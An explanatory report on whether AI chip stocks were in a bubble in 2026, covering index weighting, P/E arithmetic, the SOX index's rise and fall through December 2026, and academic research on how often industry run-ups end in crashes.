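# AI chip stocks, market bubbles and the networking bust of 2000

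## What does it mean to say that chip stocks are in a bubble or will revert?

Chip stocks are shares in companies that design or make semiconductors, such as computer processors and memory, or that build the machines used to make them. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, demand for AI chips has driven much of the rise in chip stocks. AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are processors that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Semis Take Over Tech* (2026) reports that chip companies grew from 5.05% of the value of the S&P 500, the standard index of large American companies, in 2022 to 16.67% in April 2026. That June they made up nearly a fifth of the index. By early December, the main index of chip stocks had fallen more than a third from its peak.

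The claim that chip stocks are in a bubble or will "revert" can mean several different things, and some can be true while others are false.

### Who sells what, and to whom

Making an AI chip takes several kinds of company. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell the chips but own no chip factories, so they pay a foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. TSMC gets 61% of its revenue from AI and other high-performance computing, according to *Semiconductor Exposure in S&P 500 Hits 18%* (Phillips, 2026). The foundry buys its machines from toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and the Dutch firm ASML. Memory makers (Micron in the United States, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea) supply DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, and HBM, a fast stacked kind that sits beside the AI chip.

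Most of the chips go to a few hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. AI developers rent much of that capacity or buy their own. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of the evidence on AI share prices, Wang and Chen (2026) cite Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. They list dependence on a handful of customers among the main risks to chip valuations.

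Companies along the chip supply chain do not all do well or badly at the same time. Early in 2026, Yardeni QuickTakes' *AI Has Turned Technology Into An Even More Competitive Sport* (2026) noted that a shortage was raising memory prices, and predicted that they would fall once new factories caught up, as they had before. It considered toolmakers safer because they sell to every chip maker that wants to expand. Chip designers' shares can also perform differently. In September 2026, AMD's rose 34% in under four weeks while Nvidia's rose 1.9%. *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed much of this to early signs of success for an AI agent from Meta, since agents need general-purpose processors as well as AI chips. The return on "chip stocks" in a given month therefore depends on how much weight each company has in the average.

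### Two indexes, two pictures

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, weights each company in the index by its float-adjusted market value, which is the share price times the number of shares that ordinary investors can trade. A company with twice the value gets twice the weight, with no upper limit. A sector's weight, or market share, is the combined value of its companies divided by the value of the whole index. The chip sector's weight therefore moves with prices, and nobody sets it at 5% or 17%.

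The chip sector's weight also depends on which companies the index admits. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Indices Methodology* (2026) requires a company to be US-domiciled, a status that S&P assigns. It also excludes American depositary receipts (ADRs), the certificates through which many foreign shares trade in New York, so TSMC adds nothing to the chip weight. A newly floated company must normally trade for twelve months before it can join, and in June 2026 the committee declined to waive that rule for giant listings. Markets Media's *S&P Does Not Change MegaCap Eligibility for Indices* attributes the decision to the view that size alone should not justify an exception. When a large company from another industry joins, the weights of chip companies already in the index shrink. If newcomers from other industries worth a tenth of the index join and no large company leaves, a sector at 20%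 drops to about 18% without any change in share prices.

The PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index, or SOX, holds the 30 largest chip and chip-equipment companies with a US listing. Foreign companies are eligible, but if they are listed through American depositary receipts (ADRs), only the shares on deposit for those ADRs count. At each quarterly rebalancing, Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026) limits the three largest companies to 12%, 10% and 8% of the index, and every other company to 4%.

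A US chip index without those ceilings, from the index firm MSCI (2025), had 60% of its value in Nvidia and 18% in Broadcom in July 2025. In the SOX, the same two companies could have held at most 22% between them at a rebalancing. *Glad I've been diversified* (Ro, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 31.9% from 6 October to mid-November 2026, while the S&P 500 fell only 3.3%. A fall the size of Nvidia's takes not quite 4% off an index if the company is 12% of it, and about 19% if the company is 60%. The SOX is thus closer to an average of the industry, while the chip weight in the S&P 500 depends heavily on a few giants. The SOX also measures only the price of chip stocks, without comparing them to the rest of the market, so a fall in the SOX does not by itself show what happened to the sector's share of the market.

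### Why a sector's weight moves

Market value equals yearly profit times the price-earnings ratio (P/E), the number of years' profit that investors pay for a share. That holds for one company, for a sector and for a whole index. Dividing the sector's value by the index's value gives

$$\text{sector weight} = \frac{\text{sector profits}}{\text{index profits}} \times \frac{\text{sector P/E}}{\text{index P/E}}$$

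This is an identity, true by arithmetic as long as both P/Es use the same kind of profit, either last year's or the forecast for the coming year (which gives a "forward" P/E). It can't predict whether the weight will fall, but anyone who expects it to has to say which part of the identity will fall.

The same calculation works for chips within the technology sector, because Yardeni publishes their share of both profits and market value. In April 2026 chip companies accounted for 47.1% of the sector's forecast profits and 41.9% of its market value, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Information Technology Creative Destruction On Speed*. By late September their share of profits had risen to 53.8%, while their share of value had fallen to 41.2%. Dividing the share of value by the share of profits shows that the chip P/E fell from 89% of the sector's to 77%. Investors were paying less for each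 dollar of forecast chip profit, but rising forecasts hid the decline. In September chips also traded at a lower multiple than the S&P 500, at 16.5 times forward profits against 19.2.

So the high weight of chips in September rested on profits rather than on a high P/E. This is evidence against the view that investors in 2026 were simply paying excessive multiples, but it is weaker than it looks because the profits were forecasts. Analysts expected chip earnings to grow by 113% in 2026 and by another 73.5% in 2027. If a share costs 10 times forecast profit and only half that profit arrives, the buyer has paid 20 times actual profit. A low P/E can mean that a share is a bargain or that investors no longer believe the forecast. In December, when the industry's forward P/E had fallen to about 10, Yardeni (2026) observed in *If The Economy Is Less Cyclical, Then So Are Earnings* that chip stocks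 tend to sell off, and their P/Es to drop, when investors think profits are near a cyclical peak.

Profits in turn depend on sales and the profit margin. The September forecasts implied that chip companies would keep 51 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. If competition halved that margin, profits would halve even if sales stayed the same.

An invented example shows how differently a weight can shrink. Suppose that a sector earns $45 billion a year and the rest of the index $180 billion, and that investors pay 18 times profits for everything. The sector is worth $810 billion out of $4,050 billion, a weight of 20%. Here are three ways for it to reach 10%:

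| | Start | Sector profits fall | Sector P/E falls | Rest of index outgrows sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector profits ($bn) | 45 | 20 | 45 | 54 |
| Sector P/E | 18 | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Sector value ($bn) | 810 | 360 | 360 | 972 |
| Value of rest of index ($bn) | 3,240 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 8,748 |
| Sector weight | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Change in sector's shares | – | −56% | −56% | +20% |

If the sector's profits fall, its share of index profits drops from 20% to 10% and its P/E stays equal to the index's. If its P/E falls instead, the sector still earns 20% of index profits, but its P/E drops to 8, half the index's P/E, which the sector's fall has lowered to 16. The shares lose 56% in both cases. The loss is more than half because the index shrinks along with the sector. In general, a sector that starts at weight *w* must lose a fraction 1/(2 − *w*) of its value to halve its weight if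 the rest of the index doesn't change.

In the last column, the sector earns more than before and its shares are up by 20%, but the rest of the index has grown to 2.7 times its earlier size. That growth would be extreme over one year, but over ten years it works out to about 10% a year.

### Price reversion and weight reversion

"Chip stocks will revert" can therefore be two forecasts. Price reversion is a fall in share prices back towards their level before the run-up, where a run-up is a very large rise in an industry's share prices within about two years. Weight reversion is a fall in the sector's share of the stock market's total value towards its long-run average. Shareholders lose money in a price reversion, but in a weight reversion they may either lose money or just gain less than other shareholders, as in the table's last column. Chip prices can also partly revert without any change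 in the sector's weight, as would happen if every share in the market fell by 40%.

How much this matters depends on how far the weight has to travel and how fast. A decade ago chip companies made up 3% to 4% of the S&P 500, as Nasdaq Dorsey Wright record. To go from 20% back to 4% while the rest of the market stands still, chip shares would have to fall by 83%. If chip shares themselves stood still, the rest of the market would have to grow sixfold, which takes nearly 19 years at 10% a year. Someone who is confident that no industry keeps a fifth of the market for ever may well be right and still have said very little about what chip shares will do by 2028. (There is also no law that the old average is the right one to return to.)

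### Three meanings of "bubble"

In the strictest sense, a bubble is a price above what expected future profits justify. The word has that meaning from here on unless otherwise noted. Economists value a share by adding up the cash it should bring its owner in each future year, after reducing later amounts to account for waiting and risk. Wang and Chen write the price as that fundamental value plus a remainder, which is the bubble. Investors need not be foolish to buy into one. They can knowingly overpay in the hope of selling for more, as long as the overpriced part grows fast enough to make up for the risk. If investors want 9% a year and see a one-in-ten chance each year that the bubble bursts and wipes out that part, it has to grow by about 21% in every year that it survives.

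Showing that there is a bubble in this sense requires forecasts of sales, margins, investment and interest rates that a sceptic would accept, and small changes in those forecasts can change the answer a lot. If a company pays out all its profits, and those profits are discounted at 9% a year and grow by 4% a year for ever, a fair price is 20 times next year's profit. At 6% growth it is 33 times. The extra two percentage points raise the fair price by two thirds, yet nobody can observe growth that far in the future. Wang and Chen also adopt an objection from the economist Eugene Fama that a price may look too high only because the analyst used the wrong model of value. They suggest working through several scenarios and looking for companies whose prices are too high in all of them, which is sensible but narrows the disagreement without settling it.

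Others use "bubble" for a run-up followed by a crash. This definition is easy to apply because it requires only a record of prices and an agreed threshold. In the sections that follow, a crash means a fall of 40% or more from the peak within two years of a run-up. The label can be applied only after the crash; beforehand, one can only estimate the probability of a crash. The label also leaves open whether buyers made a mistake, because shares can crash through bad luck that no one could have foreseen, and overpriced shares can decline slowly for a decade without crashing. Wang and Chen cite work by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that steep run-ups in an industry raise the odds of a crash but do not reliably lead to poor returns on average.

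In the remaining, statistical sense, a bubble is an explosive price series, meaning that the price tends to rise faster the higher it already is. Tests for this need a long run of prices but no opinion about value, and they can work while the price is still rising. But explosive profits also produce explosive prices, as Wang and Chen point out, so when profits are forecast to double in a year, a test on price alone can mistake profit growth for a bubble. A test on the ratio of price to profits is more informative, provided the profits are real.

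### Useful and overpriced

None of these definitions depends on whether the technology works. The internet changed the economy, but many internet shares in the late 1990s still cost far more than their later cash flows could justify. One reason is that a technology can create enormous value while its suppliers keep little of it. If competition drives down the price of computing, the gain goes to the people who use it. Another reason is that buyers may have already paid for the growth. Suppose investors pay 60 times profits for a chip maker. If its profits triple but investors then pay a more ordinary 18 times profits, its shares fall by 10%.

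Wang and Chen, writing in May 2026, judged chip makers better supported than most other AI companies because their sales and margins already existed. But they saw several ways those profits could shrink. For example, customers might place duplicate orders during a shortage and cancel them later, or rival chips might force margins down. They worried that investors would treat profits earned during a shortage as permanent, which could happen even if AI were used everywhere.

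## How far did chip stocks rise and fall between 2022 and December 2026?

The SOX ended 2022 at a little over 2,500, a month after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 June 2026 it closed at a record 14,634.72, nearly six times as high. By 4 December it had fallen 36%, to 9,362.48, but was still 32% above its level at the start of the year.

The table gives the main closes. The closes for the end of 2025 and 20 November are Nasdaq figures cited in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). Most of the others come from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

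| Date | SOX close | Against June record | Against end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083.13 | – | – |
| 23 April 2026 | 10,078.57 | – | +42% |
| 22 June | 14,634.72 | record | +107% |
| 30 September | 12,628.62 | −14% | +78% |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | −27% | +51% |
| 5 November | 9,011.14 | −38% | +27% |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | −31% | +43% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | −43% | +19% |
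| 30 November | 9,438.71 | −36% | +33% |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | −32% | +41% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −36% | +32% |

### The rise to June 2026

The index roughly doubled between the end of 2022 and 22 November 2024, when it stood at 4,955.80, according to YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)* (2024). It gained another 43% by the end of 2025, then more than doubled in under six months. Over 60% of the rise in points from the end of 2022 to the record came in 2026.

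The steepest part of the rise began at the end of March 2026, when American shares reached their low for the year during the war in Iran. By the start of June, the technology sector of the S&P 500 had risen nearly 47% from that low, more than twice the gain of the whole index (Reuters, *Analysis-US tech stocks' market dominance reaches new heights and presents new risks*, 2026). Micron had risen 230%, and Intel and AMD more than 160% each. Reuters attributed the gains to higher profit forecasts, which analysts had raised because of spending on data centres. The SOX first closed above 10,000 on 23 April and rose another 45% over the next two months.

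A small number of very large companies accounted for most of the rise. Over nine weeks, the S&P 500 beat an equal-weighted version of the index by the widest margin for any nine-week period since 1990. One fund manager compared the leading shares to a race car going 200 miles an hour.

Nvidia's shares were down 2.6% for the year on 5 November, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026), while the SOX was still up 27%. They had peaked at a record $239.24 in October, four months after the index. So the 2026 surge came more from memory and general-purpose processors than from Nvidia, the company most people associate with AI chips.

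### July, and a partial recovery

The SOX had its worst month of the year in July, right after its record close. It fell 20.6%, more than it lost in either October or November. June cannot have ended above the record close, so July must have ended at about 11,620 or lower.

Chip shares then recovered some of the loss. On 13 August they lifted the S&P 500 to a record close of 7,799.80, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Record as Semiconductors Drive the Gain* (2026). Two days earlier the SOX had been trading at about 12,118, according to *费城半导体指数涨3%，报9916.56点* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. That was still 17% below its June record, so other shares had risen enough to offset the chip losses. The SOX fell towards 11,250 in mid-September and finished that month at 12,628.62.

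### October to December, and what the press blamed

The SOX fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, the first time since the autumn of 2008 that it had lost more than 10% in two consecutive months. Reporters offered reasons for most of the big daily falls, but all of those reasons are conjecture. A reporter who has to explain a large move the same afternoon will pick a reason from whatever news came out that day. Large moves in either direction can be hard to explain. On 27 November, for example, the index rose 4.69%, and EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 4.69% Ahead of December Earnings and Investor Events* (2026) found no specific cause in the companies' own announcements.

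**Intel's forecast, 30 October.** The SOX fell by more than 7% during the day and Intel's shares by 28%, according to 每日经济新闻 in *美股半导体板块集体重挫 SOX指数跌7% 英伟达、AMD、博通、英特尔跌幅均超过8%* (2026). Press accounts blamed a disappointing forecast from Intel. But even a company at the index's 4% weight ceiling takes only about one percentage point off the index when its shares fall 28%. The forecast could explain the other six points only if investors took it as bad news about other chip makers too. They may have, but prices alone can't show that.

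On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, the SOX fell 12.25%, its biggest daily loss since March 2020. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported fears that the result would stall the building of data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028. Voters had also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction, according to Gioino's *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026).

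The timing only partly fits the regulation story. On 4 November, with the result already known, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose 3% and Nvidia fell only 3%. The companies most directly exposed to a building pause fell further that day. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which sells power and cooling equipment for data centres, lost 13%. Their falls are better evidence for the regulation story than the general rout a day later. By 13 November the SOX was back within about 1% of its level before the rout, even though the election result had not changed.

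The same fall had other possible causes. Reuters also mentioned doubts about the return on AI spending and the rise in American interest rates since late summer. Higher bond yields can hurt chip shares by reducing what a future dollar of profit is worth today and by making it harder for smaller cloud companies to borrow money for chips. The cost of insuring the debt of one of these companies, CoreWeave, rose to a record that day. Qualcomm and Arm had also just published weak results. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) concluded that market coverage had not established the election as the sole cause, which seems right.

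(Some reports put the day's fall at 11.5%. EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) gives 11.48%, along with a fall of 13.53% for AMD, which International Business Times has closing down 17.3%. The smaller numbers are probably readings from before the close. Something similar happened on 4 December, when the SOX was down about 7% during trading and finished down 6.4%.)

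**Huang's resignation and the sell-off, 12 to 23 November.** Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November after revelations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy (Reuters, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026). Nvidia's shares dropped that morning, but the SOX closed above 10,000 the next day. The index then lost 17% the following week, including 10.73% on 20 November. That took it 42.5% below its record, past the 40% this report uses to define a crash. The next section discusses whether it counts as one.

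Nvidia had published its results that week. Revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier, and the company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter. On the same day, its chairman said the board had no plans to bring Huang back. On Monday 23 November the board reinstated him, apparently at President Trump's urging (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The shares opened 33% higher at $165.57, so they had closed at about $125 on Friday.

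The jump in Nvidia's shares came moments after the announcement, which links the news to the price about as clearly as markets allow. Sam North, an analyst at the broker eToro quoted by Varghese in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, took it to show "how much of the AI trade still rests on one man". The numbers for the sector don't support so broad a claim. Nvidia's shares fell about 39% between 30 October and 20 November. Even if Nvidia had the maximum 12% weight in the SOX, this would have taken less than five percentage points off the index, which fell 21%. Some of the other 16 points could be alarm spreading from Nvidia to other companies. But on 24 November, with Huang back in charge, the SOX fell another 7.88%.

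**OpenAI's growth, 4 December.** The SOX fell 6.4% that Friday, after closing just above 10,000 on Thursday. Ehsan cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely changed in two months and was almost 20% below the company's own target. Nvidia had also announced that it would miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report and expected to file by 9 December. We cannot tell how much of the drop was due to each piece of news.

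### How much of the rise was left

Measured from the end of 2025, the SOX had lost 70% of its gain by 4 December 2026, and it would have had to fall another 24% to lose the rest. Measured from the end of 2022, it had lost about 44% of its gain. Someone who bought on 23 April, the first day above 10,000, was down 7%, while someone who bought in early December 2025, when FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor (NASDAQSOX)* (2025) shows the index between 7,000 and 7,300, was up about 30%.

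The autumn fall came from a lower P/E rather than lower profit forecasts. On Yardeni's figures, the forward P/E of chip companies fell by about 39% between late September and early December, while the SOX fell only 26%, which implies that forecast profits rose by roughly a fifth. Part of that rise is automatic, because the twelve-month forecast period moved forward and analysts expected profits to keep growing. The calculation also mixes the S&P 500's chip companies with those in the SOX. Still, the gap is wide enough that analysts can't have been cutting their forecasts by much.

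### Who lost the most

In November, shares in Nvidia fell 25.45% and shares in Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centres, fell 26.21%, but shares in Broadcom fell only 0.55%. All three companies depend on spending by the same few hyperscalers, so if investors had generally lost faith in that spending, Broadcom's shares should have fallen much further.

Which stocks fell most also changed from day to day. On 5 November Nvidia lost 9.3%, while AMD lost 17.3%, Micron 17.5% and the toolmaker Lam Research 16.4%. Micron and AMD had been among the biggest winners of the spring, and such shares often fall furthest when investors rush to sell. Over the whole month Nvidia did much worse than the index, which suggests it had problems of its own.

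Two large funds show the same shift. In early December, the VanEck Semiconductor ETF had about 17% of its money in Nvidia, and the iShares Semiconductor ETF had about 6%.

| | October | November | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanEck fund (more Nvidia) | −14.2% | −14.0% | −26% |
| iShares fund (less Nvidia) | −17.1% | −12.3% | −27% |

The fund with less Nvidia lost more than the other fund in October but less in November. Their total losses over the two months were almost the same, so avoiding Nvidia would have saved an investor very little.

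Losses varied even more outside the chip sector. CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November. Amazon and Alphabet, which buy far more chips and have other businesses to pay for them, fell only 2% to 2.5% in the rout of 5 November.

### The sector's share of the market

Chip stocks made up about 2% of the S&P 500 ten years ago by one estimate, and 3% to 4% according to Nasdaq Dorsey Wright. Their weight was 18% by May 2026, according to Phillips, and nearly 19% in June. The whole technology sector, including chips, reached 39.4% on 1 June.

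Chip companies' weight in the S&P 500 rose by less than the SOX did. If those companies had gained 45% between late April and the June record and other shares had not moved, their weight would have gone from about 17% to over 22%. It rose less than that partly because other shares rose too. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Nvidia, which had a comparatively weak spring and has a much smaller weight in the SOX than among the S&P 500's chip companies.

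On 26 October the research firm Hedgeye put chip stocks at about 14% of the American market, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip stocks now make up 14% of U.S. market cap* (2026) repeated the figure. Most of the drop from June's 19% could come from differences in what the two figures count. In Yardeni's data, chips were 41.2% of the technology sector's value in late September. If technology was still about 39% of the S&P 500, as in June, chips were about 16% of the index.

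Hedgeye divided by the value of the whole American market, and the S&P 500 makes up only about four fifths of that. The rest includes thousands of smaller companies and any large, newly listed ones that the S&P committee has not yet admitted. A 16% share of the S&P 500 is therefore about 13% of the whole market, and chip companies outside the index could account for the remaining percentage point. Hedgeye did not explain its method, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the figures.

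Chip companies' weight in the S&P 500 had fallen again by December. On 4 December the index was about 6.5% below its August record, while the SOX was 36% below its own record. If the S&P 500's chip companies had fallen as much as the SOX since June, their weight would have been roughly 13%. It would then have lost more than 40% of its rise since 2022, when it was 5%, but would still have been over two and a half times that level.

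## How often do run-ups like this end in a crash, and can price data show it in advance?

When an American industry's shares have at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, they have then crashed a little over half the time. Yet an investor who bought every such industry at that point and held for two years would have roughly broken even on average. Both results come from a reply to Eugene Fama, a Nobel-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. In 2013 Fama told an interviewer that the word "bubble" drove him nuts, and he challenged other economists to predict the next one (Guo, 2026, *Are we in an AI bubble?*).

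Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable steep fall. A price that is too high doesn't meet this definition unless investors could have predicted the fall from information they had at the time.

### Forty run-ups since 1928

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, took up the challenge with monthly returns on 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. In their study an industry has a run-up when its shares have

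- returned at least 100% over the past two years,
- beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years, and
- returned at least 50% over the past five years, which keeps out industries that are merely recovering from a slump.

The industry must contain at least ten companies, and larger companies count for more in its average. The run-up is dated to the first month that meets all three conditions, and no other run-up in that industry is counted for the next two years. A crash is a fall of 40% or more in the industry's shares from any point in the two years after that month.

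Greenwood and colleagues found 40 run-ups, 21 of which ended in a crash. An industry had a 14% chance of crashing in an ordinary two-year period, so a crash was nearly four times as likely after a run-up.

Fama was right about average returns, though. After a run-up, an industry's shares returned an average of 7% over the next year and 0% over the next two years, and the two-year return matched the market's. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%. Health-care shares met the definition of a run-up in April 1978 and returned another 70% over the next two years. Software shares met it that August and returned 128% over the same length of time.

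The industries that crashed usually kept rising first. On average, they gained another 30% and peaked six months after they qualified. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999, rose a further 113% over 17 months, and then fell so fast that someone who had held for the full two years lost 32%. A short seller (someone who borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price) who correctly predicted that crash could have gone broke before it happened. Electronic equipment, the group that included chip makers, qualified in December 1999, peaked three months later and lost 75%.

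### Larger run-ups crashed more often

The 100% threshold is arbitrary, so Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count with lower and higher thresholds. They also did the count for broader sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012. The table includes an industry only if its own return and its return above the market both clear the threshold. A "boom" is a further gain of at least 40% above the return on Treasury bills during the next two years.

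| Threshold over two years | US run-ups | Crashed | Boomed | Average return above market, next two years | Run-ups abroad | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% | 51 | 67% |

Volatility alone doesn't explain why crashes are more likely after a large run-up. Volatile shares are more likely to boom as well as to crash, but after a run-up only the odds of a crash rose. Greenwood and colleagues also compared industries with equally volatile shares, and those with a large run-up still crashed far more often.

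The rows overlap, because an industry that gains 150% has passed 100% on the way. If the 21 American run-ups in the 125% row all belong to the 40 in the row above, then only about 5 of the remaining 19 crashed. So most of the danger seems to lie with industries that went well beyond doubling. (This is approximate, since the two-year clock starts later at the higher threshold.)

These percentages are uncertain because they come from so few cases. With 21 crashes in 40 run-ups, sampling error alone gives a range of about 37% to 67% for the true rate. For 12 crashes in 15, the range is 55% to 93%. Even those ranges are too narrow, because they treat every run-up as independent. Software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment all crashed after the technology boom of the late 1990s, and they count as four crashes. The result also depends on the exact rule used to identify run-ups.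 When Greenwood and colleagues sorted months only by how far an industry had beaten the market, a 100-point lead went with a crash probability of about 35%.

### Signs that set the crashes apart

Investors have more information about an industry than its price, so Greenwood and colleagues compared features of the run-ups that crashed with those of the run-ups that didn't. They measured each feature in the month when the run-up first met the study's definition of one.

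The clearest difference between the run-ups that crashed and those that did not was acceleration, the two-year return minus the return in the first of the two years. It averaged 123 percentage points in the run-ups that crashed and 91 in the others. A price that doubles in a few months is a worse sign than one that doubles over two years. In the crash group, 34% of companies had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5% in the past year, against 22% in the other group. Volatility in the crash group had also been rising relative to other industries, newer companies' shares had outperformed older ones', and the whole stock market was more expensive. The market's price was about 25 times its average inflation-adjusted profit over ten years, against 19 times for the run-ups that did not crash.

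In the American data, two plausible signs, trading volume and sales growth, didn't distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Volume was high in nearly all of them, and sales were growing fast in both groups. The sales finding matters for AI chips because people often cite soaring sales as evidence against a bubble.

With eleven features and forty cases, some differences will look significant by chance. In the American data, only acceleration remains significant under the strictest correction for this, and only at a lenient 10% level. Six features remain significant under a looser correction, which allows about one in ten findings to be false. Most of the six also distinguished crashes abroad, though many of those run-ups were local versions of the same booms.

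Greenwood and colleagues then tried using the signs to decide when to sell. Over one year it was almost impossible to beat simply holding the industry's shares, because even a correct warning came too early. Over two years the signs did help, and sellers did better by moving into Treasury bills than into other shares. In the two years after the run-ups that crashed, the whole American market lost 13% on average. (Testing a strategy on the same history that revealed the signs flatters it, as they acknowledge.)

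Signs of trouble are harder to read in a single company. Greenwood and Christian Stolborg later studied 5,306 cases in which one company's shares doubled within a year, reached a high price relative to sales or assets, and then lost at least half their value within 24 months. These cases can't be used to estimate the odds of a crash, because the sample includes only shares that crashed. Evidence Investor concludes from the research that bubbles do not become obvious before they burst. Firstlinks' *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* concludes from the same research that even someone who knew for certain that a share was in a bubble shouldn't expect it to plunge soon.

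### Whole countries crash less often

Crashes have been much less common after booms in national stock markets. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) collected yearly returns for more than 40 markets, mostly from the early twentieth century to 2014, and found 72 cases of a market doubling in a calendar year. Only three lost at least half their value the next year: Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994. Six doubled again. Five years after the boom, 15% were at less than half their level at the end of the boom year, and just over a quarter had at least doubled again.

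Goetzmann also studied slower booms, in which a market doubled over three years, a definition chosen to include the American markets of 1928 and 1999. He found 460 of these, and about 10% had halved five years later. In an earlier draft that adjusts returns for inflation, he found 58 one-year doublings instead of 72 and a 17% chance of the market halving within five years, so the choice of data makes little difference.

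Goetzmann's figure is 15% and Greenwood and colleagues' is 53% partly because they define a crash differently. Goetzmann looks at where the market stands on a fixed later date and requires a loss of half. A market that rises by another 60%, then falls 60% from its peak, ends up only 36% below its starting point, so Goetzmann doesn't count it as a crash. Greenwood and colleagues do, if the fall happens within two years. A national market also contains many industries, so when one collapses, the others limit the overall loss.

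The two studies' estimates are closer on how much a boom raises the risk of a crash. In Goetzmann's data, about 6% of all markets halve over five years, whether or not they have boomed, so a one-year doubling multiplied the risk by about two and a half. For industries, the multiple was nearly four. The industry figures are the better guide to chip stocks, because chips are an industry. But Goetzmann is right that people remember booms mainly when they end badly. For example, shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese bank, doubled in 1602 and did not fall back to their old price until 1683.

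### Applying the rule to chip stocks

Ned Davis Research, an American investment research firm, applies the Greenwood rule to industry groups in the S&P 500. Chip stocks met the rule in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Meet Harvard's Criteria for a Bubble* (2025), and semiconductors accounted for three of the nine cases since 1991, possibly including the 2025 run-up. The firm calls every such case a bubble, whether or not a crash follows, so the count is evidence that chip stocks are prone to run-ups but doesn't give the odds of a crash.

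*Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* (Rivas, 2025) reports the firm's comparison of 2025 with the dot-com peak. Chip stocks had returned 470% over five years, compared with more than 900% by March 2000. Companies that individually met the rule made up 17.9% of the S&P 500's value in late October 2025, compared with 31.5% in March 2000. Pat Tschosik, the strategist behind the analysis, thought it was too early to call the peak and warned that the rule doesn't show when a run-up will end. The SOX doubled over the next six months.

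The SOX needs a separate calculation because it weights companies differently. It rose about 166% in two years, from roughly 5,500 in late June 2024 to a record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June 2026. The S&P 500 was at about 5,460 in June 2024, and even its August 2026 record of 7,799.80 was only 43% higher, so the SOX beat the market by at least 123 percentage points. The SOX would still clear both 100% hurdles if its starting level were wrong by 300 points in either direction, and the five-year hurdle is far lower.

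In US data, the probability of a crash after a run-up of this size was between 53% and 76%. The 80% figure doesn't apply here because it covers only industries that also beat the market by 150 percentage points.

The SOX's acceleration also resembles that of past run-ups that crashed. The index ended 2025 at 7,083. Even if it had already been that high in June 2025, its acceleration by June 2026 would be 137 percentage points, above the average of 123 for run-ups that crashed. The true figure is probably higher. Real Investment Advice's *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* reports that the iShares Semiconductor ETF, a fund that tracks a similar index, had gained 244% from its April 2025 low and 58% since mid-March 2026.

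Measured by daily closes, the run-up ended in a crash within five months of the peak. A crash here means a 40% fall from the record, which for the SOX is a fall to 8,780.83. The index closed below that level on 20 November and was below it again on 25 November. EconoTimes reported that the index gained 411.84 points in the next session to close at 9,186.71, which implies a close of 8,774.87 on the 25th, six points below the threshold.

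The SOX hasn't crashed yet by the study's measure, which uses monthly data. It ended November 36% below its record close. The June month-end can't have been higher than that record, so the fall between the two month-ends is at most 36%. Monthly data exclude the closes of 20 and 25 November. The comparison is also inexact because Greenwood and colleagues include dividends and let the largest companies dominate an industry's return, whereas the SOX leaves out dividends and caps the weight of its largest members.

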